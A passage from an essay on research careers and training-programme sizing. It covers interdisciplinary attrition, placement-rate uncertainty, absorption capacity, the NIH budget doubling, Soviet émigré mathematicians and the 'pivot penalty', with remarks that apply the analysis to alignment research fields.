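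They scored each paper by its references. They sorted the scientific literature into 14 broad disciplines and identified the one that a paper cited most. The score is the share of references that fall outside it:

interdisciplinarity = 1 − (references to the main discipline ÷ all references)

A paper with 40 references, 24 of them to biology, would score 0.4, about the average in the data. Each researcher's starting score was the median score of the papers they published from five years before their doctorate to one year after it.

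Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing about eight years after graduating. For those between the 10th and 75th percentiles, it took more than 20 years. Researchers between the top 1% and the top 10%, and those in the least interdisciplinary quarter, also left sooner than this middle group. It was therefore safest to have a clear home discipline and do some work outside it.

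Berkes and colleagues note that eight years is close to when someone who has done a postdoc would be considered for tenure, a permanent professorship. Departments usually decide who gets tenure, and most represent a single discipline. Interdisciplinary papers were less likely to end up among the least cited, so the papers do not seem to have been the problem.

These early departures could reduce a new field's mentor capacity, the number of entrants that experienced researchers can supervise well at one time. Students of interdisciplinary advisers tended to do interdisciplinary work themselves, even in papers written without the adviser. If many of the first entrants leave within eight years, few will remain to train the next group, and the field may then depend on established researchers who move in from elsewhere. Berkes and colleagues found a similar pattern in biomedicine, where research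 became more interdisciplinary mainly because people who had started in one discipline later broadened their work.

The study cannot show that working between disciplines caused anyone to leave. Students chose their own topics, and those who combined biology with computing may already have been planning to join a company. They also had more employers to choose from. The published curves combine people who graduated over four decades, so if a larger share of the top 1% graduated recently, the general shortening of careers could explain part of the gap.

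Another problem is that Berkes and colleagues took their publication histories from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A computational biologist who joined a computer science department and published only at computing conferences could look like someone who had stopped publishing. This mistake is most likely for the people with the highest scores.

Still, dismissing the result would be unwise. Earlier studies that Berkes and colleagues cite found that interdisciplinary graduates had lower starting salaries and less stable jobs, which suggests that most of them did not leave for something better. But the results cover only biomedicine, and they don't show what happens once an area gets its own departments and journals, as bioinformatics partly did. The risk is probably greatest for those who enter before then.

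### When researchers stop publishing

Many people who stop publishing have good jobs. Walsh, one of Milojević's co-authors, told Georgia Tech that former researchers could be using their training in teaching, research administration or industry, but the team could not find out where they had gone. Most of the 1999 bioinformatics graduates went to companies, and any who then stopped publishing would appear as losses on a survival curve.

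Differences between subjects fit this explanation. Boothby and colleagues found that about 13% of American chemists published their last paper in a given year, compared with 7% of researchers in earth and space science. Chemistry, engineering and biomedical research all had high turnover, and all have strong links to industry. A high exit rate could therefore mean that a field's graduates are in demand, but it could also mean that universities have no room for them. Publication records alone cannot distinguish the two.

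Researchers who keep publishing do not necessarily have secure jobs. Menard and Shinton (2022), in *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, cite an estimate that a third of university researchers in the United Kingdom had been on temporary contracts for more than ten years. Such a researcher counts as a survivor on every curve described above, but may never have had a permanent post.

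Some researchers also return after they stop publishing. *Bridging Through Absence* (Chakraborty, Jana and Gayen, 2026) found that 1,425 of 113,637 early-career researchers had resumed publishing after a gap of three years or more. Earlier work by the same group found that nearly 90% of researchers with an early gap never returned. If that holds elsewhere, a rule that counts people as leavers after three years without a publication would misclassify roughly one in ten of them.

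A longer gap avoids more of these errors but delays the results. Berkes and colleagues used papers up to 2018 and a five-year rule, so they could measure completed careers only for people who had stopped before 2014. Researchers could learn almost nothing this way about a field only six years old. Boothby and colleagues instead estimated how often publishing careers in each field continued after gaps of various lengths, then adjusted their counts to allow for people whose apparent first paper actually marked a return to publishing.

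Changes in authorship are harder to correct for. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) explains how larger teams lengthen everyone's publication list. If 100 researchers write 100 papers a year with two authors per paper, the average researcher gains two publications. With five authors per paper, the average rises to five, although the group has produced no more work. Leibel studied more than 200,000 early-career researchers and found that recent cohorts appeared on more papers, but that their output was flat or falling when credit was divided among co-authors.

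This could distort survival curves in both directions. A student who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements may now be listed as an author, and so enter the cohort and leave it a year later. Careers then look shorter even if nobody's job has changed. A former researcher whose old laboratory keeps adding their name to papers will seem to have stayed. Leibel's main sample includes only people who published for at least ten years, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

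Larger teams may also explain part of the rise in scientists who never lead a paper. If each paper has only one leader, the share of scientists who never lead one will grow with team size. In theoretical physics, authors usually appear in alphabetical order, so the first name does not show who led the work. Supporting roles have probably grown because laboratories have become more specialised, but the move from 25% to 60% may overstate that growth.

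### How a programme should track its leavers

The people who run a training programme can avoid most of these problems because they know who has left and can ask those people what they are doing. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* shows that this is possible over long periods. It covers 2,284 people who finished a doctorate or postdoc at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory between 1997 and 2020.

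The programme should record each person's job at fixed intervals, for example six months, two years and five years after they leave. A web page that lists what alumni are doing "now" mixes people who left last month with people who left six years ago, so a change in the totals may reflect only how long ago people left. The six-month check can show who had trouble finding any position. But a fellow who has moved straight to another fellowship looks well placed at six months, and it may not be clear whether a job followed until the two-year or five-year check.

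Staff should also fix the job categories before any replies come in, or they will be tempted to stretch "working in the field" to fit the people they have. Leaving out an inconvenient category also inflates the share counted as staying in the field. *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* reports that 51% of 781 neuroscientists held research-focused academic jobs. Before the analysis, the researchers had dropped 52 people who worked outside science because the group was small and varied. That was reasonable, but including them would have lowered the figure to about 48%. Without them, everyone in the sample had a job connected with science.

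Suppose that 100 people have left a programme, and two years later it asks what they are doing. Sixty reply:

| Situation two years after leaving | People |
|---|---|
| Lasting post in the field | 20 |
| Fixed-term job in the field | 16 |
| Another fellowship or course in the field | 12 |
| Job outside the field at similar pay and seniority | 7 |
| Job outside the field at lower pay or seniority | 3 |
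| Looking for work | 2 |
| No reply | 40 |

Of the programme's 100 entrants, 60 replied and 48 of those are still in the field, so the programme could report a placement rate of 80%. This is accurate only if the same share of the 40 who did not reply are still in the field. The true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them are, to 88%, if all of them are. Narrowing that range from the replies alone requires an assumption about the other 40.

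If *N* people left, *R* replied and *S* of those are in the field, the true rate lies between *S* ÷ *N* and (*S* + *N* − *R*) ÷ *N*. The width of this range is the share who did not reply, here 40 percentage points. The reported 80% is close to the top of the range. If those who did not reply were half as likely as the others to be in the field, the true rate would be 64%. People with good news may be more willing to answer, so a true rate below 80% seems more likely than one above it, though someone busy in a new job might also ignore the email.

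The choice of category matters just as much. Only 20 of the 48 have a lasting post, so the rate for lasting posts is between 20% and 60%. A programme that reported only "80% still in the field" would hide this from applicants.

The same calculation can be applied to real figures from the 1999 bioinformatics survey. The programmes had placed 53 graduates but could name employers for only 42, of whom 34, or 81%, had gone to the private sector. Depending on where the other 11 went, the true share was between 64% and 85%. Even the lower figure is a majority, so the uncertainty does not change the conclusion that most graduates had gone to companies. For the imaginary programme above, the uncertainty could affect whether the programme deserves another grant.

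The best remedy is to trace more of the people who didn't reply. Staff can write to them again, ask their former supervisors, or check public profiles and employers' websites. If staff trace 30 of the missing 40 and find 12 of them in the field, the known total rises to 60 and the range narrows to between 60% and 70%, which rules out the earlier headline figure of 80%. Follow-up is easier if staff get permission for it, and a lasting email address, before people leave.

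The starting number should include everyone who began the programme. If another 20 people had dropped out before the end and nobody knew what became of them, the lower limit would fall from 48% to 40%. Small programmes should publish counts with the percentages, because in a cohort of ten, one person changes the rate by ten percentage points. Applicants to alignment fellowships could reasonably ask for the same numbers.

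Even a complete placement rate does not measure stranding. To find out who is stranded, the programme needs to ask people who left whether they wanted to, and compare their pay and seniority with what they could have expected had they never joined. Some of this information is easiest to collect on the first day. Otherwise, a software engineer who joins on leave from a senior post and returns two years later to a junior one will appear in the records only as someone with a job outside the field.

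## Estimating how many entrants a field can absorb

A placement rate covers only people who have already left a programme, so whoever sets the size of the next intake has to estimate how many lasting posts will be open when the new entrants finish, perhaps several years later.

One simple estimate is based on the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of people each patient infects. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, applied the idea to professors, who "reproduce" by graduating PhDs. If the number of professorships stays the same, each professor who retires leaves one vacancy, which only one of their PhDs can fill.

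reproduction number = (PhDs awarded per year ÷ professors) × years in a professor's career

Neuroskeptic's blog post *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?* uses the example of MIT, where about 1,000 faculty produced about 500 PhDs a year, or ten per faculty member over a 20-year career. Larson and colleagues found that the career average for American engineering as a whole was 7.8, so in a steady state about 12.8% of engineering PhDs can become professors. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) estimated that there was one tenure-track post for every 6.3 biomedical PhDs, enough for about 16% of them.

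The result depends heavily on the assumed length of a career. If engineering professors stayed for 30 years instead of 20, the reproduction number would be 11.7 and the chance of a professorship 8.5%. The chance has also changed over time, falling from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and then levelling off, according to *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024).

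The estimate also depends on how a field's boundaries are drawn. Environmental engineering had the highest average reproduction number in Roy and colleagues' data, at 17.3, but some universities count its students and staff under civil engineering. When they combined the categories, the figure dropped to 6.3. This problem is worse in a new field, where people may not agree on who belongs.

Neuroskeptic mainly objects that many PhDs, perhaps most, do not want to be professors. Roy and colleagues cite a survey of 3,253 graduate students in which fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. Blume-Kohout and Clack cite another in which 39% of life-science students found research-focused faculty jobs "extremely attractive" early in the PhD and 33% near the end. If only a third of biomedical PhDs compete for professorships, each post has about two contenders instead of six. But some students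 probably lose interest because they learn how few posts there are, so their stated preferences may understate the shortage.

Companies also offer long-term jobs. According to *From goal to outcome*, a study of biomedical careers, the number of life-science PhDs working in the United States quadrupled over about 50 years without a matching rise in faculty jobs, and the private sector absorbed much of the growth. Counting only professorships would therefore overstate how many PhDs could be stranded.

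### Allowing for growth

A new field is also unlikely to be in a steady state. A formula for its absorption capacity can follow the way Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, model faculty openings:

openings per year = lasting posts × (growth rate + exit rate)

Suppose a field has 400 lasting posts, adds 15% a year and loses 8% of its staff a year. Growth creates 60 openings and departures create 32, for a total of 92. If 180 people a year finish training and want to stay, the field has room for about half of them. The table shows what happens at other growth rates.

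| Growth in lasting posts | Openings per year | Share of 180 leavers with a place |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 92 | 51% |
| 5% | 52 | 29% |
| 0% | 32 | 18% |
| −8% | 0 | 0% |

If growth stops, openings fall by almost two-thirds.

If growth held at 15% a year, openings would pass 180 in the sixth year. A funder who trained people ahead of demand on this basis would be relying on five more years of uninterrupted growth. *Current Research System "Unsustainable"*, an article in The Scientist, quotes Alberts and his co-authors blaming biomedicine's troubles on an "erroneous assumption of never-ending rapid growth".

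The exit rate should cover only people who leave the field's lasting posts altogether, because a researcher who changes employer opens one post and fills another. Professors postponed retirement during the recession that began in 2007, so the exit rate can fall just as growth stops. If that happened in the example and the rate dropped to 6%, there would be 24 openings instead of 32. Some openings will also go to experienced people from other fields. If they took a quarter of the 92 openings, entrants would have 69, enough for 38% of those who want to stay.

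The estimate must use the growth rate of lasting posts, which can differ from that of the field. Boothby and colleagues used a related formula for the American research workforce, in which annual growth is the share of researchers who leave each year times the number of entrants per leaver minus one. With their averages of 11% and 1.26, the workforce grows by about 2.9% a year (0.11 × 0.26). Health research grew fastest, at around 5%, but most of its expansion was in early-career roles, so using 5% would overestimate future lasting posts.

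People who fail to find a post one year may apply again the next. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives the example of 500 new PhDs a year competing for 100 jobs. After five years, as many as 2,000 people could still be looking. In the field with 400 posts, after three years without growth, 444 people would be waiting. If none of them gave up, they and the next 180 leavers would compete for 32 openings, and about 5% would succeed.

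### Why training overshoots

So far the number of leavers has been fixed at 180. In practice it depends on how attractive the field looked when they enrolled, which is how the swings in the cobweb model begin.

Suppose 180 students a year start a six-year doctorate in the example field, and employers suddenly want 100 more people than they can find. Pay rises by 10%. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimated that each 1% rise in the relative pay of biomedical scientists led to 3.4% more new graduate students. At that rate, the entering class grows by 34%, from 180 to 241. None of the extra students can take a job for six years, so pay stays high and the next five classes are just as large. When the first of these classes graduates, the six together contain 366 extra people for 100 extra jobs. Pay then falls and fewer students enrol, but those already in training keep entering the job market. Several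 years later the small classes graduate, and employers may face another shortage.

Swings of this kind are probably larger in a new field because each class is large compared with the existing workforce. American biomedicine produced about 8,300 PhDs a year between 1999 and 2010 and employed about 280,000 people. A class 34% larger would have had about 2,800 extra graduates, equal to 1% of that workforce. In the example field, 61 extra graduates equal 15% of the lasting posts.

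Blume-Kohout and Clack found that biomedical students respond to current conditions, which supports the model. They found no clear link between the number of students enrolling and pay or employment six years later. To separate the effect of pay from other influences, they used changes in drug-company research spending, which should affect students mainly through pay and jobs. Their 3.4% estimate falls within the 2.5% to 4.5% range earlier researchers found for engineers. But each test used only eight years of data, all from an unusual period in NIH funding, so the results are weak evidence that students never look ahead.

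Forward-looking students would make the swings smaller, because fewer would enrol when pay was high if they knew that several large classes were already in training. Ryoo and Rosen found some foresight among engineers, using a model with 40 years of data, a much better basis for studying repeated booms. Even so, they doubted that young adults usually know enough to make accurate forecasts. Engineering students also had to look only about four years ahead and could learn from earlier booms and busts. Students entering a new field have no earlier cycle to learn from, so the simple cobweb model may describe them better.

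### The NIH doubling

A funder can cause the same overshoot without any rise in pay, as the doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 showed. In *Double research funding?*, Jaffe describes training more scientists and building more laboratories as the natural response. The increases then stopped, and by 2007 NIH spending was 6.6% lower than in 2004 after inflation.

Universities had borrowed money to expand and had hired researchers whose salaries depended on grants. The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012) reports that applications for the R01, the NIH's standard grant to an individual investigator, rose from about 24,240 in 1998 to 29,573 in 2003. The success rate fell from over 30% at the start of the doubling to 20% in 2006, and recovered only to 22.2% in 2009. These figures imply at least 7,200 successful applications in 1998 and about 6,100 in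 2009. One reason for the drop is that much of the extra money went into larger grants, with a typical grant growing from $247,000 to $388,000 a year.

Permanent academic posts did not keep up with the number of trainees. Agres's *Best and worst of times for biomedical scientists* reports only modest increases in tenured and tenure-track jobs. According to *Shaping the Future of Research*, a report by junior scientists, the number of biomedical graduate students rose from about 46,500 in 1993 to almost 71,000 in 2012. The share of life-science PhDs in a tenure-track post five years after graduating fell from 17.3% in 1993 to 10.6% in 2010. Blume-Kohout and Clack cite a study of people who began prestigious NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1992 and 1994. Eight years later, while the NIH budget was doubling, only 27% had tenured or tenure-track posts.

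In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists John Van Reenen and Richard Freeman explain the aftermath of the boom with the accelerator model. A company buys machines when demand rises and stops once it has enough, even if demand stays high. Research hiring follows the same pattern. It depends on how fast research spending is growing, so openings can fall sharply when a budget merely stops growing. People who trained during the boom "bear much of the cost of the deceleration". In the full study, Van Reenen and Freeman argue for directing more awards to younger researchers, who have longer careers in which to use what they learn.

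This is a before-and-after comparison of one field, so other events could explain part of what happened. The recession probably worsened the job market after 2007. But the success rate had already reached its low point in 2006, and the number of graduate students had been rising since before the doubling.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* provides a more carefully designed test. It studies a sudden increase in the number of researchers that was unrelated to demand for them. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the West and developed different specialities. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not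 chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of its mathematicians settled in the United States, which already had 29,392 active mathematicians. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet specialities. They compared how output changed after 1992, allowing for each person's usual output and career stage.

A mathematician whose work overlapped completely published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with no overlap, or about 2.2 fewer from 1992 to 2008. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that period, so the loss was about a third. Few mathematicians had nearly complete overlap, so the typical loss was much smaller.

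Young mathematicians were the most likely to leave. Complete overlap roughly tripled the rate at which those with less than ten years' experience stopped publishing, with no clear effect on the rate for more experienced mathematicians. Working at an institution that hired an émigré raised the chance of moving elsewhere by about ten percentage points among those who had first published after 1980, but not among their older colleagues.

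American mathematics departments that awarded doctorates had barely more full-time faculty with doctorates in 1994–95 (6,147) than in 1990–91 (6,008). The chair of mathematics at Harvard and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians join American departments, and all refused. In 1991–92, people from the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe took 13% of new faculty jobs. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs had reached 12% in 1991, and the American Mathematical Society named competition from recent immigrants as a leading cause.

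The 336 émigrés were more than twice as many as the 139 posts that the departments added over those four years. Their effect can seem surprisingly large because they made up only about 1% of active mathematicians. A funder could make the same mistake by comparing an intake with the total size of a field instead of the number of openings, which is what matters to entrants.

The comparison with a training programme is imperfect. Before 1992 the émigrés had published an average of about 18 papers each, compared with seven for the Americans, so they were much stronger competitors than new graduates. They also competed for space in journals. Borjas and Doran found larger losses in countries that received more émigrés and in countries whose mathematicians competed more in international journals, so a shortage of posts explains only part of the decline. Some of those who stopped publishing may have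 taken well-paid jobs in finance.

### Mentors as a second limit

A field with plenty of openings may still lack people to train its entrants. Its yearly mentor capacity is:

entrants per year = mentors × trainees each can supervise at once ÷ years of supervision

If 150 of the 400 people in lasting posts can supervise two trainees each, and training takes three years, the field can take on 100 entrants a year.

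To compare this with the limit set by posts, suppose a funder wants three-quarters of those who hope to stay to find a lasting post. With 92 openings a year, the field can produce about 123 people who hope to stay. If 80% of entrants finish and want to stay, it can admit 153 a year. Mentors are then the tighter limit, at 100. If growth stops and there are only 32 openings, the same calculation gives an intake of 53, so posts become the tighter limit even though no mentor has left.

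Borjas and Doran provide some evidence that supervision matters. They cite Fabian Waldinger's finding that when leading scientists left Germany in the Nazi era, the doctoral students they left behind suffered, but their former colleagues did not become less productive. In American mathematics, students with a Soviet émigré as adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Strong students may have chosen strong advisers, but the difference remained among students at the same institution.

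Evidence about overcrowding is weaker. When the NIH supported a larger share of graduate students at entry, a smaller share of the class finished within six years. Blume-Kohout and Clack suggest that departments admitted weaker students, or that some students left for good jobs. Overstretched supervisors could also have contributed, but the study did not measure supervision. The finding on completion also rests on only five years of data.

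If a field lacks the numbers for these calculations, a funder can ask employers about the last applicants they turned down. If employers left posts empty because applicants lacked the skills, more or better training could help. If more money would have let them hire several of the finalists, the field has too few posts. Bioinformatics seems to have moved from a shortage of skilled applicants in the 1990s to a shortage of posts by 2003.

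A shortage of posts and a shortage of mentors need different remedies. If posts are scarce, adding mentors only increases the number of people looking for work. If mentors are scarce, creating a long-term post for an experienced researcher adds both a job and supervision, although the field may have to recruit that person from elsewhere.

### Setting the intake

Some people doubt that anyone should set a number. 4gravitons' *How Much Academic Attrition Is Too Much?* (2026) reports finding no organisation with a considered view of how many academics should leave. The physicist Jacques Distler replied that preventing people from leaving at one stage means turning people away at an earlier one. He would admit as many able and interested people at each stage as the money allows. 4gravitons answered that funders already shape the population when they decide how many doctoral, postdoctoral and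 faculty positions to pay for. That seems right, and those decisions still affect how many researchers the field has when a funder declines to set a target.

Distler's approach works best where people who leave can use their training elsewhere. Where they can't, the estimate should start from current openings instead of a forecast. A funder can count the lasting posts that went to entrants in the past year, and add future posts only when someone has committed the money for them. In the example, 32 openings from departures and 20 funded new posts would make 52, which supports an intake of about 87 with the same target as before. The calculation is the same for alignment research, although the inputs are harder to find.

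Current openings can mislead a funder who doesn't also count everyone already in training, including people in other programmes. Current pay misleads students in the cobweb model in the same way. If 200 people are due to finish over the next two years and the field has 52 openings a year, it already has more than enough candidates.

Admitting students in stages limits the harm from a mistake. A programme that could justify 87 places might fill 60 now and decide on the rest six months later. Shorter training also helps, because fewer classes enrol before the first one reaches the job market. In the cobweb example, a two-year course would have produced 122 extra graduates before anyone saw the results, compared with 366 from a six-year doctorate.

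The funder should write down in advance what would make it cut the next intake. For example, it might cut the intake by a third if entry-level openings fall by a quarter over a year, or if an organisation that pays for a fifth of the field's posts announces that it is withdrawing. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they are easier to agree on before a programme has staff and applicants who depend on it. Checking placement after two years is useful but gives warning slowly, since the market for new mathematicians collapsed in less than two years.

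A cut in intake should apply to people who have not yet started, and the programme should hold enough money for current trainees to finish. Intake should rarely fall to zero. The example field has 32 openings a year even without growth, and a programme that closes completely may help cause the next shortage.

Applicants should see the same figures. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues recommend fully disclosing the risks of a PhD to slow overproduction, though they warn that the system has no easy solution. Disclosure will not help much if funded places keep multiplying, because students respond to available funding as well as to job prospects.

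If a field is cautious about intake and growth continues, some posts will stay empty and some research will be delayed. Employers can fill some of those posts within months by hiring experienced people from other fields, as drug companies did in bioinformatics, but someone who has spent six years training for a post that no longer exists has far fewer ways to recover the loss.

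## Recruiting from other disciplines and keeping skills portable

A new field begins with people who trained for something else, and some of them have to go back if lasting posts fail to appear. Both happened in American physics. More than 5,000 people with doctorates entered the subject from other fields or from abroad after 1930, according to Europhysics News' *More Physicists than Jobs in the USA* (1971). Arrivals still outnumbered departures in 1967, but by 1970 more people were leaving than arriving. How much people lose in either move depends largely on how much of their knowledge is useful in the new job.

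### What people can take with them

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so only at the firm that provides it. The same distinction applies to research fields. Training in statistics is general, while learning the quirks of one sequence database is specific.

Becker's theory also predicts that workers will tend to pay for general training themselves, by accepting low wages while they learn, much as doctoral students do. A firm has little reason to pay for it, because a rival can hire the worker away afterwards. An entrant who accepts low wages to learn field-specific skills takes a bigger risk, since those skills can raise their later wages only in that field.

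Most skills fall between the two types, so later economists often describe a job as a set of tasks. On this view, people who change jobs keep the value of their skill at the tasks the two jobs share. Suppose a computational biologist spends half her week writing and testing software, a quarter on statistics, and a quarter working out what the results mean for the genes she studies. A bank's data team could use her experience with software and statistics, which take up three-quarters of her week. A drug company might use nearly all of her experience. If she had spent most of her time correcting entries in a sequence database, the bank could use much less of it, even if her degree and job title were the same.

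The three-quarters overlap in tasks does not predict how much of her pay she would keep. She might earn more at the bank, because banks pay well. But she would have to learn the business, her publications would count for less, and she would have few contacts to recommend her.

Much of what bioinformaticians learn seems useful elsewhere. *Bioinformatics Curriculum Guidelines* lists skills that a task force identified by examining 75 of the 130 vacancies posted on a professional society's job board over four months and by surveying core facility directors. The list includes programming, database design, machine learning and statistical modelling, which employers in many industries want. It also includes proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) and regulatory genomics, which have little use outside the life sciences.

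### What a change of direction costs established researchers

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measures what happens when researchers "pivot", or move away from their earlier work. It analyses 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1980 to 2015.

They used the journals a researcher cites as a guide to what that person knows. For each author, they compared the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the author's papers from the previous three years:

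pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of citations

To calculate the cosine similarity, you multiply the two counts for each journal, add up the results, and divide by the "length" of each set, which is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. If a researcher's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites B four times and journal C three times, only B appears in both sets, so the sum is 40 × 4 = 160. The lengths are 50 and 5, so the similarity is 160 ÷ 250 = 0.64 and the pivot size is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Someone who cites the same journals in the same proportions has a pivot size of 0, and someone who cites none of them has a pivot size of 1. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology classes instead of journals.

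The further researchers moved, the less often others cited the new work. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer. The gap was wider among the most cited papers. Papers in the lowest tenth for pivot size were three to seven times as likely as those in the highest tenth to be among the most cited, depending on the cutoff Hill and colleagues used, which ranged from the top 10% to the top 0.1%.

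Most moves are less extreme. When researchers published in a field new to them, out of 22 broad fields, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to 0.7. In recent years, a rise of that size was associated with a drop of about two percentage points, or roughly 40%, in their chance of writing a paper in the top 5%.

These figures cover only published papers. Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the third that did not appear count as failures, the chance that a very large pivot leads to a highly cited paper falls by another third.

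Hill and colleagues compared different papers by the same person, which accounts for lasting differences in ability but not for the possibility that researchers change direction because their work is already going badly. Retractions provide a better test, because researchers who rely on someone else's paper do not choose when a journal withdraws it. The team followed 18,505 authors who had cited someone else's paper at least twice before it was retracted. Compared with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journals and years, these authors changed direction more after the retraction, and their new papers were less likely to be highly cited. This is good evidence that changing direction reduces the impact of a researcher's work. But the retraction could also have harmed their work in other ways, so the change of direction may not account for the whole decline.

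COVID-19 was the opposite case, in which an urgent problem drew researchers in. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020. The papers were too new to have many citations, so the team judged them by how often other papers in the same journals had become highly cited. Larger pivots were again associated with worse results, even though in 83% of fields the researchers who worked on COVID-19 had better records than those who did not. But the pattern was less consistent for COVID-19 papers, appearing in 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers that year. Strong demand for new work may have reduced the penalty in some fields, or the smaller number of papers may have made the estimates less reliable.

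Collaborators seem to help. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors produced more successful papers, and COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more authors than was normal for their fields. But the penalty for moving remained in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors. It also affected both younger and older researchers, and papers with and without grant funding. A programme that finds good collaborators for its entrants can improve their chances but should not expect to remove the penalty.

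### Is a less-cited paper a worse one?

Citations may miss much of what a newcomer contributes. A physicist who teaches ten biologists to build better models could help a field more than citations to her own papers would show. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, published an evaluator's comments on an earlier version of the pivot study. The evaluator thought Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that delayed rewards or changes in journals' preferences could explain some of the results.

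Delay is probably not the main explanation, since Hill and colleagues found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five and ten years. They also found that patents with larger pivots had lower market values, judging by how the owner's share price moved on the day of the grant. But they measured the success of individual papers and patents, and a field could still gain from newcomers whose own work does less well. The editors of Nature responded to the study by arguing that a willingness to explore new fields should be "incentivized, encouraged, and celebrated," in the words of Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

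The evaluator also questioned measuring pivots by journals instead of fields. The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues used 154 fields, but journals could be a particularly poor guide in a new area. A researcher who starts citing a newly founded journal will seem to have moved, even if the topic is the same. Conferences cause a similar problem, because publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. In ten fields, bigger pivots did not go with lower impact, and the three largest of these were small computing specialities. The larger computing fields showed the usual penalty, but its size is uncertain for alignment research, much of which appears at computing conferences.

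### What it costs to change subject before a PhD

The pivot study included only people with at least five papers or patents, who already had expertise and contacts to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of these, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their most recent degree.

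Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between subjects using published estimates of how much the wording of research abstracts differs from one subject to another. The average pivot scored 0.305, about the distance from physics to astronomy. After they allowed for grades, test scores, research experience and other differences, the average pivot was associated with a 0.80 percentage point lower chance of admission (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 1.4 points). The overall admission rate was 15.0%, so this is a relative fall of 5.3%.

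This penalty is small, equivalent to a drop of 0.06 in an undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale. Applicants who had taken part in a mentored undergraduate research scheme were 8.1 points more likely to get in. That difference is ten times as large as the average pivot penalty, though students who get places on these schemes may be stronger in other ways.

Changing subject was also associated with slower progress after admission. The average pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, the rate at which students who have not yet graduated do so at any given time. A lower hazard can come from students taking longer, dropping out, or both, so this does not mean that 10.7% fewer students eventually graduated. The true reduction in the hazard could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

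Xiang and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in publications or citations to make up for this. People who changed subject were also not reliably more likely to be among the most successful fifth of their cohort. A modest gain is still possible, since the estimate for the average pivot was about 8% more publications, with a range from 2% fewer to 19% more. The team found no publication record for 28.4% of the students and assumed that they had published nothing, which was probably wrong for some of them.

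The graduation results cover only students who were admitted. If committees admitted only the most promising applicants from other subjects, the penalty for a typical applicant could be larger. But people who like novelty may be more likely both to change subject and to leave before finishing, in which case changing subject did not cause the delay. In the PubMed data, researchers who began between disciplines also tended to have shorter publishing careers, but the same doubt about cause applies.

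A recommender who works in the target field may help, but the evidence is uncertain. The average pivot was associated with a 1.07 point lower chance of admission for applicants without such a recommender, and a 0.27 point lower chance for those with one. On the main measure of distance, the 95% interval for the benefit runs from about −0.2 to 1.8 points, so it includes no benefit. Xiang and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit on both of the other measures they tried. Even a precise estimate could not show that the letter itself helped, because applicants who can get such a letter have often already studied or worked with somebody in the field, and that experience may persuade the committee instead.

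### Leaving physics after the funding fell

American physicists had to move in the other direction when research funding fell. In 1970, about 3,000 people with physics doctorates were competing for about 2,000 posts. About 1,100 of the 1,500 new PhDs (73%) found an acceptable position, compared with 900 of the experienced physicists (about 60%). These figures come from an American Physical Society committee report, summarised in Europhysics News. The committee thought new graduates did better because they were cheaper and more mobile, and because their professors and departments helped them look.

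The committee estimated that about 1,500 people with doctorates had left physics altogether, equal to roughly 7% of all those working in the field in 1967. Others went abroad, including 14% of those who graduated in 1970. Half of these graduates were American citizens, and some of the rest may have been going home. Many physicists also took temporary posts. Physics Today links the crash to a lasting expansion of postdoctoral jobs, and by 2004, 67% of new physics PhDs reported that they would take one.

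These sources contain much less information about the work people found outside physics. The committee suggested that hospitals, secondary schools and junior colleges could employ more physicists, but this doesn't show where physicists actually went. The placement survey described earlier gives no pay or seniority for those who left, so how much they lost by leaving is unknown.

How easily a physicist could move depended partly on the speciality. Particle physics had about 1,500 researchers with doctorates and was not expected to grow, but more than 1,000 graduate students were already past their first year. The committee predicted that at least 75% of these students, and probably more than 90%, would have to find work outside the field. Nuclear physics was not growing much either, but its graduates had more options because their training was also relevant to medical physics, nuclear power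 and the study of solids.

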